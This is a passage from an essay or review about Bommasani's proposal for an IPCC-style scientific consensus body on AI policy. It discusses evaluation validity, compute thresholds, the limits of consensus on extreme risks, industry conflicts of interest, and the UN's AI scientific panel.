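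His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. When they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms and may set out rival interpretations. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the evidence. The IPCC aims to inform policy without prescribing it.

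Bommasani chooses sensible subjects for a first attempt. One is which tests of AI models measure what they claim to and how much they cost to run. Another is whether the computing power used to train a model is a good way to decide which models a law should cover. Researchers disagree about both but can collect evidence now. He accepts that science can't determine how large a burden to place on companies.

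The case for seeking consensus is much weaker for extreme risks. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus favours outcomes scientists can estimate and plays down extreme possibilities. In 2007, for instance, the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists couldn't yet model it well. A reader who looked only at the range could easily have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case. Experts on AI disagree most about the extreme risks, so a consensus statement might omit what a minister most needs to hear about.

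The conference also depends heavily on money from the AI industry, and many attendees work for companies that the policies would regulate. Bommasani thinks rules on conflicts of interest can manage this, as they do in peer review. But recusal, which lets a reviewer decline to judge a colleague's paper, would be harder to use here because a large part of the field has an interest in how governments regulate AI.

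The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI modeled on the IPCC. Bommasani, who had already written his proposal, added a note that the panel's function was still unclear. He was more concerned that its role might be at risk after President Trump's remarks at the United Nations in September 2025. Whichever body takes on the work could state a consensus on whether a particular test is reliable. It could also publish the full range of estimates for the chance of a catastrophe, with the reasons for each.
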